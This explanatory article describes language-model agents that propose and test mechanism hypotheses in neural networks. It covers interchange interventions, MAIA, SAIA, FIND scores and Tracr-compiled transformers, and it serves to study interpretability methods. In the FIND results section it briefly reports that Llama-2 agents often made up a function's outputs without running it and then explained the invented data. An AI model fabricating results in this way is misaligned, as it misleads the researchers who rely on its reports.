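# Language-model agents that propose and test hypotheses about how neural networks work

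## What these agents do and what counts as a hypothesis about a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by describing what its internal parts do. For most of the field's history, researchers did this by hand. They looked at what made some part of the network active, guessed its function, altered something, watched the output, and guessed again. Since 2023, several groups have built systems in which a language model does some of this work. An *interpretability agent* is a language model that uses tools to run experiments of its own choosing on a network and revises its explanation based on the results. The *target network* is the network, or the part of it, that the agent is trying to explain.

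Anyone who holds the target network's weights can record every number it computes between input and output, and can overwrite any of them. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that unobservable variables, the usual problem in causal inference, do not arise here. The researcher still lacks a description that a person can follow, such as "this component detects that a name has occurred twice" in place of several million multiplications, and a way to tell whether that description is true.

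### Components and the tools for studying them

A neuron is a single unit whose activity at a given point in the input is one number. Transformers, the standard design for language models, read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They also have two larger kinds of component: attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLPs, which are blocks of neurons that work on one token position at a time. A *circuit* is a subset of these components that together produce a given behaviour, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Interpretability researchers have studied this task more than almost any other.

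A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) teaches that individual neurons are poor units of interpretation. The common remedy is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which learns a dictionary of many directions and expresses the network's activity as a sum of a few of them. Each direction is called a *feature*, and people can often match it to a recognizable concept. However, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that SAE features were no better than neurons for locating the variables of a hypothesized algorithm inside a network. The most successful method used the algorithm itself to guide the search.

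Some tools only observe the network. An attention pattern shows which earlier tokens a head draws information from. The *logit lens* applies the final output step to activity from the middle of the network, skipping the remaining layers, to show which next words that activity favours.

Other tools change the network's internal activity. *Activation patching* replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another and measures how the output changes. *Steering* adds a feature's direction to the network's activity to see whether the output moves towards the concept people have assigned to that feature.

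### Why a hypothesis has to predict an intervention

A neuron that becomes active at every full stop might be preparing the network to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a running count of sentences. The description "active at full stops" is correct in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Silencing the neuron would help distinguish them. The next word should lose its capital if the neuron prepares for capital letters, while the damage should appear wherever the network later relies on the number of sentences if the neuron counts them.

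A *mechanism hypothesis* is a claim about what a component computes, or about which algorithm a set of components carries out, that predicts the effect of an intervention. The prediction is required because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Researchers often train a probe, a small model that tries to read some piece of information off a network's activity. Geiger and colleagues construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, plays no part in producing the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) therefore uses two separate tests for a verbal explanation of a neuron. The first checks whether the neuron is active on all and only the texts that the explanation picks out, and the second checks whether the neuron transmits the named concept to the rest of the network.

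The standard worked example, also from Geiger and colleagues, is a network that takes three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and returns their sum. Its answers are always right, but that doesn't show how it computes them. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) note in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, because one can always add useless steps. A person would probably add the first two numbers and then the third, so one hypothesis is that a certain location in the middle of the network carries *a* + *b*. A rival hypothesis is that it carries *b* + *c*.

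The test is an *interchange intervention*, which uses activation patching to check whether a part of the network plays the role of a variable in a proposed algorithm. The experimenter runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and gets 6. The experimenter then runs it on a source input, (4, 5, 7), and records the activity at the chosen location. Finally, the experimenter runs the base input again, replaces the activity at that location with the recorded activity, and lets the rest of the network finish the calculation. If the location carries *a* + *b*, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it carries *b* + *c*, the output should be 1 + 5 + 7 = 13. If the location plays no part in the sum, the output stays at 6.

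A location that carried *a* + *c* would also give 13 (4 + 2 + 7), so that result is not conclusive. A second source input, (2, 5, 9), distinguishes all the cases that give the same result with the first.

| What the location carries | Output with source (4, 5, 7) | Output with source (2, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the sum uses | 6 | 6 |
| *a* | 9 | 7 |
| *b* | 9 | 9 |
| *c* | 10 | 12 |
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 10 |
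| *b* + *c* | 13 | 15 |
| *a* + *c* | 13 | 13 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 16 | 16 |

The choice of experiment matters as much as the choice of hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the source (4, 5, 6), but any two-number sum then predicts 12, so that single swap cannot distinguish the three rival hypotheses. Their formal criterion avoids this problem because it requires the right output for every pair of inputs. Even so, no swap of the whole location can distinguish one that holds the sum of *a* and *b* from one that holds the two numbers separately, because both would behave the same way. To separate those cases, the experimenter has to look for a smaller part of the location that carries *a* alone.

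Real networks rarely pass for every pair of inputs, so researchers report the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) calls this interchange intervention accuracy. Pîslar and colleagues measured it on GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 (*a*, *b* and *c*) without error. Up to layer 4, they could locate each of the three numbers separately. At layer 11, only the total remained. Between these layers, the hypothesis that the network had added the first two numbers fitted better than the hypotheses for the other two pairs, perhaps because the model reads from left to right and cannot use the third number while processing the second. But none of the partial sums fitted all inputs. The network seems to have held different quantities for different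 inputs, a possibility that a choice between *a* + *b* and *b* + *c* would have left out.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had agents explain a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Some of the circuit's attention heads looked important through the logit lens, an observing tool, but had little effect under intervention. Gemini-3.1-Pro, one of the three language models they tried as the agent, often mistook such readings for evidence that a head affected the output.

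### The agent's loop

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to explain, one at a time, the components of circuits that people had already located.

The agent begins with a long prompt that names the component (layer 6, head 8, for instance), supplies 20 example texts from the task, and explains how to call four tools: the logit lens, attention patterns, activation patching, and a utility that lists the position of each token. The prompt also includes attention patterns and logit-lens readings that the researchers computed beforehand on ten of the texts.

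The agent uses these to write two to five rival hypotheses in each round. It then picks experiments that might tell them apart and states the purpose of each one. It may write new texts for these experiments. In the task with the sentence about Mary and John, the agent wrote "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to test whether a head responded to giving in particular or to any action between two people.

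Separate software runs the experiments and returns the numbers, which the agent interprets. If patching lowers the probability of the correct word, the component was helping to produce it. If patching raises the probability, the component was making that word less likely. No change is harder to interpret, because the component may have no influence or the two inputs may have shared the relevant information. In the second case, the agent needs a different pair of inputs. The agent then keeps, amends or drops its hypotheses and begins another round. It stops when it returns a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments. This took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

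Khan and colleagues built a stricter version called HYVE. It works on one hypothesis at a time, and before running any code it must write down which result would support the hypothesis and which would refute it. Refuted hypotheses are added to the agent's prompt as already ruled out. After three failures, the agent keeps its latest guess as tentative and moves on to the next component.

One target network outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that have been the letter x. The agent found that the first MLP's output differed in size between x and other tokens, proposed that the MLP detects x, and planned to swap its activity between x and non-x tokens in both directions. If the hypothesis is right, the network's output should shift as though the token had changed. This is a good test because few other hypotheses predict the same shift. In another network, which flags words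 typical of spam, an agent proposed that an MLP gathers evidence from earlier tokens, but planned only to disrupt the MLP and check whether performance fell. Performance would probably fall if the MLP did anything useful, so the plan did not test the claim about earlier tokens.

Agents do not always run such tests unless required to. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, the same materials without the fixed sequence of steps. It performed a causal intervention in 15 of 31 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other 4 inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. Haklay and colleagues state in capitals in their prompt that patching is mandatory, which suggests that they saw a need to require it.

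Other agents follow much the same cycle with different tools and stopping rules. MAIA, described in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024), studies vision networks by generating and editing test images. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA to name visual concepts and instructs it to conclude after 25 rounds. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) attaches concrete tests and numerical outcomes to every hypothesis and keeps a record that a person can audit.

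### One-shot explanation

The older and cheaper method is the *one-shot explanation*, which a language model writes from a fixed set of results without being able to ask for more. It began with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2.

GPT-4 wrote a short phrase describing what made a neuron active. A simulation used the phrase to predict the neuron's activity on pieces of text, and a score measured how closely the prediction matched the real activity. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* (2023) quotes a typical phrase, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

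Over 1,000 neurons received explanations that scored 0.8 or more, but OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that people still wrote better ones than GPT-4. OpenAI also noted that the method explained what activates a neuron but ignored the neuron's downstream effects, so even a high-scoring explanation described a correlation and might fail on unfamiliar text. The full-stop neuron above is OpenAI's example of this problem.

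GPT-4's explanations of neurons scored higher when researchers asked it to think of possible counterexamples and then revise each explanation based on the neuron's activity on them. This pointed towards agents, and OpenAI said it eventually wanted a model that would form, test and refine hypotheses as an interpretability researcher does. Later in 2023, in *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues let a language model choose its own inputs to an unknown function, which was fairly close to letting it run experiments inside a network.

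An agent decides what to measure next, whereas in one-shot work people choose the experiments and the language model interprets the output. A one-shot label may still be correct, and someone else may test it. Rott Shaham and colleagues regard one-shot methods as useful almost exclusively for generating hypotheses, which seems right as long as nobody treats those hypotheses as findings.

### What people fix before the agent starts

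People direct part of the investigation in these studies. They make at least five decisions before the agent issues its first call, and each decision narrows what the agent can find.

Researchers choose the task, including the kind of input used for comparison. Mueller and colleagues show that this comparison affects which question the experiment answers. If the experimenter replaces a name in the Mary-and-John sentence with a random name, the experiment tests how the network prefers the right name to a random one, which is not quite the same as how it finds the indirect object. Haklay's agent can write its own comparison texts, so it has some freedom in this choice.

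Haklay and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both choose the components themselves and give the agent a complete circuit. The agent therefore does not have to determine whether the circuit contains the right components, or whether attention heads and MLPs are sensible units.

The people who build these agents choose the tools, and in doing so they also choose much of the interpretation. The prompt for Haklay's agent repeatedly instructs it to determine whether a component passes on *semantic* information (which name) or *positional* information (where in the sentence). This is sound advice, but the published human analysis of the indirect-object circuit draws the same distinction, so an agent that reports "positional" has chosen between two options that people supplied.

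Designers choose the form an agent's answer takes. *AnyBottle* requires a description of a specific visual concept followed by a short label, which leaves no way to describe a neuron that does something other than respond to a visual concept. Khan and colleagues' scoring scheme has five categories of component. They withhold these from the agent until it has settled on a hypothesis in its own words, because seeing the categories earlier would have steered its reasoning towards them.

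Lastly, they choose how to score the agent. If the score measures agreement with a set of reference explanations, the agent gets no credit for a true finding that isn't in the set.

### Two readings, and the standards of correctness

The *hypothesis space* of a person or system is the set of hypotheses about mechanisms that it could propose. There are two ways to interpret the success of these agents. They may expand the human hypothesis space by proposing mechanisms that the people studying the network would not have thought of, some of which hold up when tested by intervening on the network. Or they may propose ideas that a competent researcher would have listed, but work through the list for thousands of components, which a person would find tedious.

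Networks may use mechanisms that people have not thought of. The middle layers of GPT-2 small matched none of the simple ways of adding three numbers, and OpenAI suggested that some neurons may represent concepts people have no words for. But agents may not propose such mechanisms, because language models learned from human writing, including the interpretability literature. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude, without running any experiments, could guess an algorithm close to the published one for a task in which a network tracks which object is in which box. They attribute this partly to the small number of behaviours that the literature documents.

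High scores are not enough to tell whether an agent forms new hypotheses or efficiently samples human ideas, because both kinds of system could score well. The evidence would have to show that an agent's hypothesis was new and held up under intervention, and even then the agent might have produced a rare human idea after many attempts. How much a study can contribute depends on where its standard of correctness comes from, and six such standards are in use.

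- **Functions that the experimenters wrote.** The agent's description should match a rule that people set down in advance; this is the simplest *known-answer test*, a test on something whose true workings its makers fixed.
- **Networks built to run a known algorithm.** This is also a known-answer test, but the agent has to explain components inside a network.
- **Published human analyses.** A *replication test* scores the agent by its agreement with an explanation that researchers have already published.
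- **Prediction scores.** An explanation does well if someone, usually another language model, can use it to predict a neuron's or feature's activity on new inputs.
- **Expert-chosen features.** The agent searches for the feature that represents a given concept, and experts' choices serve as the right answers.
- **Audits of the research itself.** Reviewers check whether the agent's code, data and experiments support the conclusions it drew from them.

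## Tests on functions and artificial neurons with known descriptions

The simplest known-answer tests use small functions in place of a network. For *FIND*, Schwettmann and colleagues generated 2,275 such functions and had language models work out what each one did by running it. In 2024, several of the same researchers tested MAIA, their agent for vision networks, partly on artificial neurons built to respond to concepts the researchers had chosen. The best agents in both studies ran on versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI has since replaced several times, so the scores reflect what agents could do in 2023 and 2024. The problems the tests exposed are less dated, because they come from how an agent searches and how researchers score the result.

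### The functions in FIND

FIND has 1,000 functions that take a number and return a number. Some are straight lines, and others are sine waves, square roots or step functions. Another 1,000 work on strings of letters, for example by reversing a word or changing its last letter to a neighbouring one in the alphabet, so that "apple" becomes "appld". The remaining 275 imitate parts of a neural network.

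Real networks are more irregular than textbook functions, so the researchers made many of the test functions more complicated. About 15% of the numeric functions are the sum or product of two simpler ones. Similar shares include random noise, are computed by a small neural network that only approximates the formula, or depart from their formula on part of the input range, where they return values close to the function's average. Seventy percent of the string functions chain two operations.

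The modules that imitate parts of a network all run on Vicuna-13B, a language model that the researchers instructed to apply one rule at a time. In 200 of them, the rule is a concept or a pair of concepts, and the module scores how closely a word relates to it from 0 to 1. The score is Vicuna's probability of answering "1" rather than "0" when asked whether the word is related. The other 75 modules look up facts, such as the capital of a country, and 50 of these have a built-in exception, such as returning "undefined" for every country in South America.

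These known answers are imperfect. Words that people had linked to a module's concept scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.08 for words linked to other concepts. But related words averaged only 0.38 for the "hiking" module, so an agent could describe its behaviour accurately and still not match its label.

The agent can run a function on any inputs, any number of times, but it can't see the code. For numeric functions, the prompt gives the range to test (−128 to 128) and includes a warning that the output may be noisy, that the function may combine several operations, and that it may behave differently on some interval. The agent has to return a description in prose, the bounds of any such interval, and Python code that reproduces the function.

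Schwettmann and colleagues score the code by running it. For a numeric function *f* and the agent's version *g*, they compute a normalized error over the range from −128 to 128:

error = E[(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²] / E[*f*(*x*)²]

An error below 0.1 counts as a success. For strings, the test checks whether the agent's code gives exactly the same output as the function on ten inputs.

To score the agent's written descriptions, the researchers trained a second copy of Vicuna to read each description and choose which of three examples came from the function it describes. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and they repeat the test ten times per function. On a sample of modules, this evaluator's scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of human readers.

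### Scores and the choice of inputs

The table gives the main results for three of the four language models that Schwettmann and colleagues compared. The smaller version of Llama-2 did about as badly as the larger one.

| Task | Llama-2-70b agent | GPT-3.5 agent | GPT-4 agent | GPT-4 one-shot | GPT-4 agent given examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric functions, code | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.33 | – | – |
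| String functions, code | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.23 | – | – |
| String functions, prose | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Concept modules, prose | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Fact modules, prose | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

Overall, the GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The Llama-2 agents often made up a function's outputs without running it and then explained the invented data.

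GPT-4's scores on the string functions depend heavily on the scoring method. Its code was right for 23% of the functions, but its prose descriptions scored 0.82 on a test that involves picking the right example out of three, for which a vague description is often enough.

The last two columns show results when the researchers supplied ten starting words, two related to the module's concept and eight unrelated. The agent's score on concept modules rose from 0.56 to 0.89. But GPT-4 also scored 0.89 when it saw the results for those ten words and ran no experiments of its own, so the experiments did not improve the score on these modules. On fact modules, experiments raised the score from 0.74 to 0.92.

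Schwettmann and colleagues attribute this to how the agents search. Without starting words, a language model tends to begin with words like "apple", "dog" and "car". A module that responds to arachnids or to the New York Times barely responds to any of these, so the agent has no evidence from which to form a hypothesis. The ten starting words solved that problem, but they came from lists that people had compiled, so people had already done the hardest part of the search.

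The agent can do well when an early guess happens to score high. For one module, GPT-4 tried six common words and got 0.98 for "car" and almost zero for the rest. It then tried other vehicles, and "bus" scored 0.98, "motorcycle" 0.95, "bicycle" 0.41, "train" 0.13, and "airplane", "boat" and "helicopter" close to zero. It concluded that the module responds to ground transportation vehicles. The true label was road transport, and the low score for "train" was a sign that "ground" was too broad.

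Code can also pass the numeric test while being wrong about where a function changes. One function stays at 9.7 for low inputs, drops steeply around *x* = 5.7, and stays at 0.7 afterwards. (Its formula is −4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(*x* − 5.7)) + 5.2.) GPT-4 tried some widely spaced values, saw that the output changed somewhere between −50 and 50, and ran every whole number in that range. The outputs were 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, which was enough to locate the drop. But GPT-4 misread the data, reported that the drop comes between −6 and 0, and put it there in its code. Applying FIND's formula to that code gives an error of about 0.04, which counts as a success.

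Later benchmarks try to separate the skill of choosing experiments from the skill of interpreting them. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) first shows the language model a hidden function's outputs on random inputs. In one condition, the model must answer from these alone. In the other, it can also submit new inputs, or propose an input with its expected output and learn whether the pair is valid. In *RevengeBench* (2026), the agent must reconstruct a hidden program from its play in a game such as poker or BattleSnake. Letting the agent design its own tests improved the reconstruction in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, and stronger models benefited most. FIND's mixed results for experimentation may therefore be partly due to the limits of the 2023 models.

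### A rule with a short exception

FIND could build a function that returns 2*x* + 10 except between 37 and 45, where it returns about 10, the average of 2*x* + 10 over the range from −128 to 128. FIND's exceptions of finite length are between 5 and 20 units long.

In the steep-drop example, GPT-4's first two rounds of queries included −128, −110, −100, −50, 0, 50, 100, 110 and 128. The new function would give the following results for five of these inputs and for one that GPT-4 did not try.

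| Input | 2*x* + 10 | Function's output |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −190 | −190 |
| −50 | −90 | −90 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 110 | 110 |
| 100 | 210 | 210 |
| 40 (not tried) | 90 | about 10 |

Two points determine a straight line, so the agent needs only two queries to find the rule, and the other seven agree with it. But none of the nine inputs falls between 37 and 45, so the results would have been the same whether or not the exception existed. If queries are 50 apart and an eight-unit exception could lie anywhere between them, the chance that a query hits it is 8/50, or 16%.

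The agent could find the exception with little effort. No finite exception in FIND is shorter than five units, so 52 queries spaced five apart would be certain to land in one, and the agent can submit many values in a single call. GPT-4 did search densely for the steep drop, but in that case the first results had already shown that something changed. Here the first results fit a line perfectly, so the agent's only reason to keep looking is the general warning in its prompt. With a real neuron, it would have no warning and no minimum length to plan around.

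The score would not reveal the mistake either. Code that returns 2*x* + 10 everywhere has an error of about 0.01 on this function, a tenth of the permitted amount. The same code would fail, with an error of about 0.21, if the exception ran from 100 to 120, a longer interval near the edge of the range, where the rule gives large values.

Schwettmann and colleagues saw the same result with facts. When a module had an exception, such as one for South American capitals, the agent almost always missed it. Modules with exceptions still scored slightly higher than those without, since only two of the ten test questions came from the exception. This matters for real networks because researchers are often looking for exceptions. For example, a network may follow a general rule but treat one group of people differently because of a gap in its training data.

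### What no query can reveal

FIND also contains a function that reverses a word and replaces the letter "a" with "b", which turns "apple" into "elppb". A program could do these two steps in either order and give the same output for every word. Even an agent with unlimited queries couldn't tell which order the program used, and it would get full marks for either answer.

To settle the order, the agent would have to read or overwrite the half-finished word during the calculation, which FIND does not allow. The agent cannot look inside even the numeric functions that run on a small neural network, although Schwettmann and colleagues note that a later version could allow this. They describe FIND as a test of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for interpretability work, and they point out that most such work looks inside the network.

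The tests also use only concepts and functions that people had already named. The concepts are Wikidata categories, such as chess, lighthouses and World War II, and most of the numeric functions come from standard mathematical libraries. Even a perfect score would therefore only show that the agent can find the right item among ideas that people already have.

### How MAIA studies a neuron

MAIA runs on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Tamar Rott Shaham said in MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* that the aim was to create an AI researcher that can run interpretability experiments autonomously. MAIA investigates a neuron by writing short Python programs that call a set of tools.

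One of MAIA's tools fetches the 15 images from a standard collection of photographs that activate the neuron most. Another uses Stable Diffusion to generate images from a written prompt, and a third edits an existing image according to an instruction. For each image it tests, MAIA receives the neuron's activation level and a copy of the image with the most activating region highlighted. It can also have a fresh copy of GPT-4V, without access to the earlier hypotheses, describe the highlighted regions or summarize what several images have in common. Rott Shaham and colleagues added this last tool to keep MAIA's expectations from biasing its interpretation of the images.

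One neuron that MAIA investigated appeared to respond to bow ties. MAIA usually starts by writing a list of hypotheses from the 15 photographs. Those photographs aren't enough to identify which part of the scene matters, because a bow tie comes with a wearer, a collar and often a formal occasion. So MAIA generated images of bow ties in different contexts, including on a pet and on a child. If the neuron is active for both, the wearer is probably irrelevant, but if it is active only for the pet, the label has to be narrower. Editing an image is a stricter test because it leaves most of the picture unchanged. If the neuron responds to bow ties, replacing the bow tie with a plain shirt should remove the activity. MAIA updates its list after each experiment and finishes with a description and a short label.

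All of these experiments change the image and observe how the neuron responds, so MAIA's labels are better tested than one-shot explanations. The labels still fall short of mechanism hypotheses because none of the experiments changes the neuron and observes the effect on the network.

### Artificial neurons and human experts

Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons to check MAIA against known answers. Each combines an object detector with a program that outlines the detected object, and returns an activation value and a highlighted image, as a real neuron would. Some respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two unrelated concepts, such as trucks or trains, or to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. The researchers took the concepts from 60,000 human-written descriptions of real neurons.

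The MAIA paper compared MAIA with MILAN, an earlier one-shot system that describes a neuron from the images that activate it most, and with eight human interpretability researchers, who used MAIA's tools and instructions on a quarter of the neurons. These researchers typically needed seven rounds of experiments per neuron, and as many as 39 for difficult ones.

Other people, recruited online, then saw the true label with two competing descriptions and picked the closer match. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time and the human experts' to MILAN's 83% of the time. They were almost evenly split between MAIA's and the experts', choosing MAIA's 53% of the time.

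MAIA, an agent from early 2024, could label simple artificial neurons about as well as a specialist using the same tools. The comparison is limited because the experts could not use methods outside MAIA's toolkit. The neurons were also easy to name, because each one had to respond to something that an object detector could find from a text description. Rott Shaham and colleagues say they could not imitate two kinds of real neuron this way: those that detect edges, and those that respond to a shape shared by unlike objects, such as the spokes of a bicycle wheel and the petals of a flower. Neurons of the second kind would better test whether an agent can describe something that has no ready-made name.

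### Real neurons

The researchers also ran MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three trained vision networks. These neurons have no known correct descriptions, so the researchers tested whether each description predicted the neuron's activity. GPT-4 used each description to write prompts for images that should activate the neuron, and also wrote prompts for unrelated images. The researchers then measured the neuron's response to both sets of images. The table shows the average response to the images that should activate the neuron. The scale differs between networks, and the human column covers only a quarter of the neurons.

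| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA beat the one-shot labels on all three networks and came close to the experts on two. These results are averages across layers, and the layers differed greatly. In CLIP's last group of layers, images chosen using MAIA's descriptions produced an average response of 4.90, against 1.39 for unrelated images. In the first group the averages were 2.10 and 2.07, so the descriptions predicted practically nothing. The human experts did no better there, since unrelated images activated the neurons more than images that matched the experts' descriptions. Early layers of vision networks mostly process simple local patterns, so describing their neurons in words and testing the descriptions with whole generated scenes may work poorly, whether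 MAIA or a human expert writes them.

To test a practical use of MAIA's judgments, Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a network to recognize four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed nearly always appeared against the same kind of background. When the backgrounds changed, the network was right 73.1% of the time. The researchers then had MAIA examine the 50 most informative neurons in the final layer, and it selected 22 that it judged to respond to a single breed regardless of background. A simple classifier using only those neurons was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 75.7% when a standard statistical method chose 22 neurons from the same data.

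This is stronger evidence than a good match with a label, because MAIA's decisions affected the network's accuracy, and no judge had to assess that effect. But the question was narrow. The prompt named the four breeds and five environments and defined the two possible verdicts, so MAIA had to test each neuron carefully but didn't have to think of what might be wrong with it.

### Where MAIA went wrong

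MAIA still needed a person to watch for mistakes. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that it sometimes drew conclusions from too few images or fixated on a single result. In one case, it generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more than any of the photographs had. It then stopped experimenting and returned a label specific to that picture, without checking whether a more general label would fit.

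The researchers call this confirmation bias. They may have contributed to it by instructing MAIA in the prompt to update its hypotheses only when an image produces a higher activation than before. An agent that follows this rule will look for the strongest response and give less weight to moderate ones, which would show how general the neuron is.

Other errors came from the tools. The image editor often failed at unusual edits, such as replacing a person with a vase, and the generator sometimes attached a property to the wrong object. MAIA then interpreted the neuron's response to an image it had not requested. Results improved when the researchers switched to DALL-E 3, a better image generator, which suggests that the tools limited the agent at least as much as its reasoning did.

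Cost also limited MAIA's use. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that rerunning MAIA with GPT-4o, a newer and cheaper model, cost about $65 for 100 neurons in one network and $116 for 100 in another. Between 10 and 20 neurons in each batch got no description on the first attempt. At those prices, labelling an SAE with 10,000 features would cost between $6,500 and $11,600. *AnyBottle* treats MAIA as impractical for an SAE of that kind and applies it only to the few concepts that pass an earlier selection step. On one reading of their success, the main appeal of agents is that they can work through thousands of components, but MAIA was too expensive to do this for most purposes.

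### An agent that tests its own conclusions

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, an agent meant to correct MAIA's tendency to stop too early. SAIA uses similar tools and ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has also since replaced. It studies a whole network's output rather than a single neuron, and looks for image attributes that the network relies on to recognize an object.

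SAIA first reaches a conclusion much as MAIA does. A separate language model then uses that conclusion to write prompts for ten images that should score highly and ten that should not. If the network's scores for the two sets are too close, SAIA receives the results and begins another round of experiments. It may take up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four. In one run, SAIA concluded that a network recognizes teddy bears best in educational settings. Among the test images, pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, with or without a classroom, so SAIA narrowed its hypothesis.

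To test against known answers, Li and colleagues built 130 artificial recognition models, each pairing an object detector with a second detector for an attribute. One model recognizes birds but gives a lower score when the bird is not on a beach. Others give higher scores to objects of a certain colour or material, or have scores that depend on the age or gender of the person in the picture.

SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' responses better than those of a one-shot method and of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model. They also beat the best of ten independent runs of that agent, so SAIA's advantage does not come simply from having more attempts. However, this score favors SAIA because it is close to the test SAIA uses to decide when to stop. When GPT-4 instead compared the descriptions with the true answers, it chose SAIA's about 60% of the time on models with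 a strong built-in preference, a real but fairly modest improvement.

Ten further models relied on two attributes each. When both had to be present, as in a detector for wooden benches on beaches, SAIA found both attributes in 80% of cases and the MAIA-style agent in none. When either one was enough, SAIA's success rate fell to 20%. Li and colleagues think SAIA stops once it has found one attribute, and its own test can easily miss the other. If the agent guesses "wooden benches" for a detector of benches that are either wooden or on a beach, every wooden bench scores highly, and benches of other materials score low unless one is on a beach. The agent missed the interval in the numeric example for the same reason, because its hypothesis was correct but incomplete and passed every test it ran.

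SAIA also described artificial models less accurately when they reversed a common association. One example is an apron detector that prefers aprons worn by men. The descriptions of these models improved with more rounds. Li and colleagues suggest that the underlying language model's own assumptions may narrow the hypotheses it considers. This matters for whether agents can go beyond human ideas, because it suggests that an agent starts with a familiar guess and that evidence can change that guess, but not easily.

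People had also supplied some of the ideas. SAIA's prompt lists types of bias to consider, including settings, demographics and lighting, and gives a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards on beaches as example answers. Li and colleagues built their test models from categories that also include colour, background and demographics.

The researchers then applied SAIA to two widely used vision models and reported previously undocumented dependencies. CLIP gives higher scores for "teacher" when there is a classroom in the background and for "scientist" in a traditional laboratory. YOLOv8, in a version trained for autonomous driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and favours cyclists seen from behind or at an angle. A person asked to list likely biases would probably have named classrooms and crosswalks early on. SAIA measured only the scores that the two models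 gave to images, so its findings don't show which parts of either network detect the classroom or the crosswalk, or how those parts affect the result.

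## Tests on networks built to contain a known mechanism

An agent can record and overwrite the intermediate steps of a transformer built to run a known algorithm, which it cannot do with FIND's functions. Researchers can also check the agent's account of each attention head and MLP against that algorithm. They build such networks either by compiling a program directly into weights or by training a network until its parts respond to interventions as the program's variables would.

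### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) present Tracr, a compiler that turns programs written in RASP into transformers. RASP is a language whose instructions correspond to things a transformer can do. Tracr turns an instruction into an MLP if it changes the value at each position without using any other position, and into an attention head if it chooses a set of positions for each position and averages their values.

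The compiler first builds a graph of the program's steps and lists every value that each step could produce. It then uses a library of hand-made parts to build an MLP or an attention head for each step, and places these in layers so that each step comes after the steps it depends on.

The standard example is a three-line program that outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The first line assigns each token 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the 1s and 0s over the selected positions. In the compiled network, an MLP carries out the first line and an attention head in the next layer carries out the other two.

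| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| MLP's output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions the head averages over | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Network's output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Rival: fraction of "x" in the whole sequence | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The rival hypothesis in the last row agrees with the network only at positions two and four. An agent that checked only the final output could never reject it, because at the last position "so far" always means "the whole sequence".

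Another good test input is "x a c a", which changes only the last token. The running fraction would then be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, so the first three outputs would not change. Under the rival hypothesis, all four outputs would fall from 1/2 to 1/4.

That input shows what the network computes but not which parts compute it. To test the claim about the MLP and the head, the experimenter runs "x a c x" and replaces only the MLP's output at position four with its output at that position on "x a c a". If the head averages over the positions so far, only the fourth output changes, from 1/2 to 1/4, whereas every output changes if the head averages over the whole sequence.

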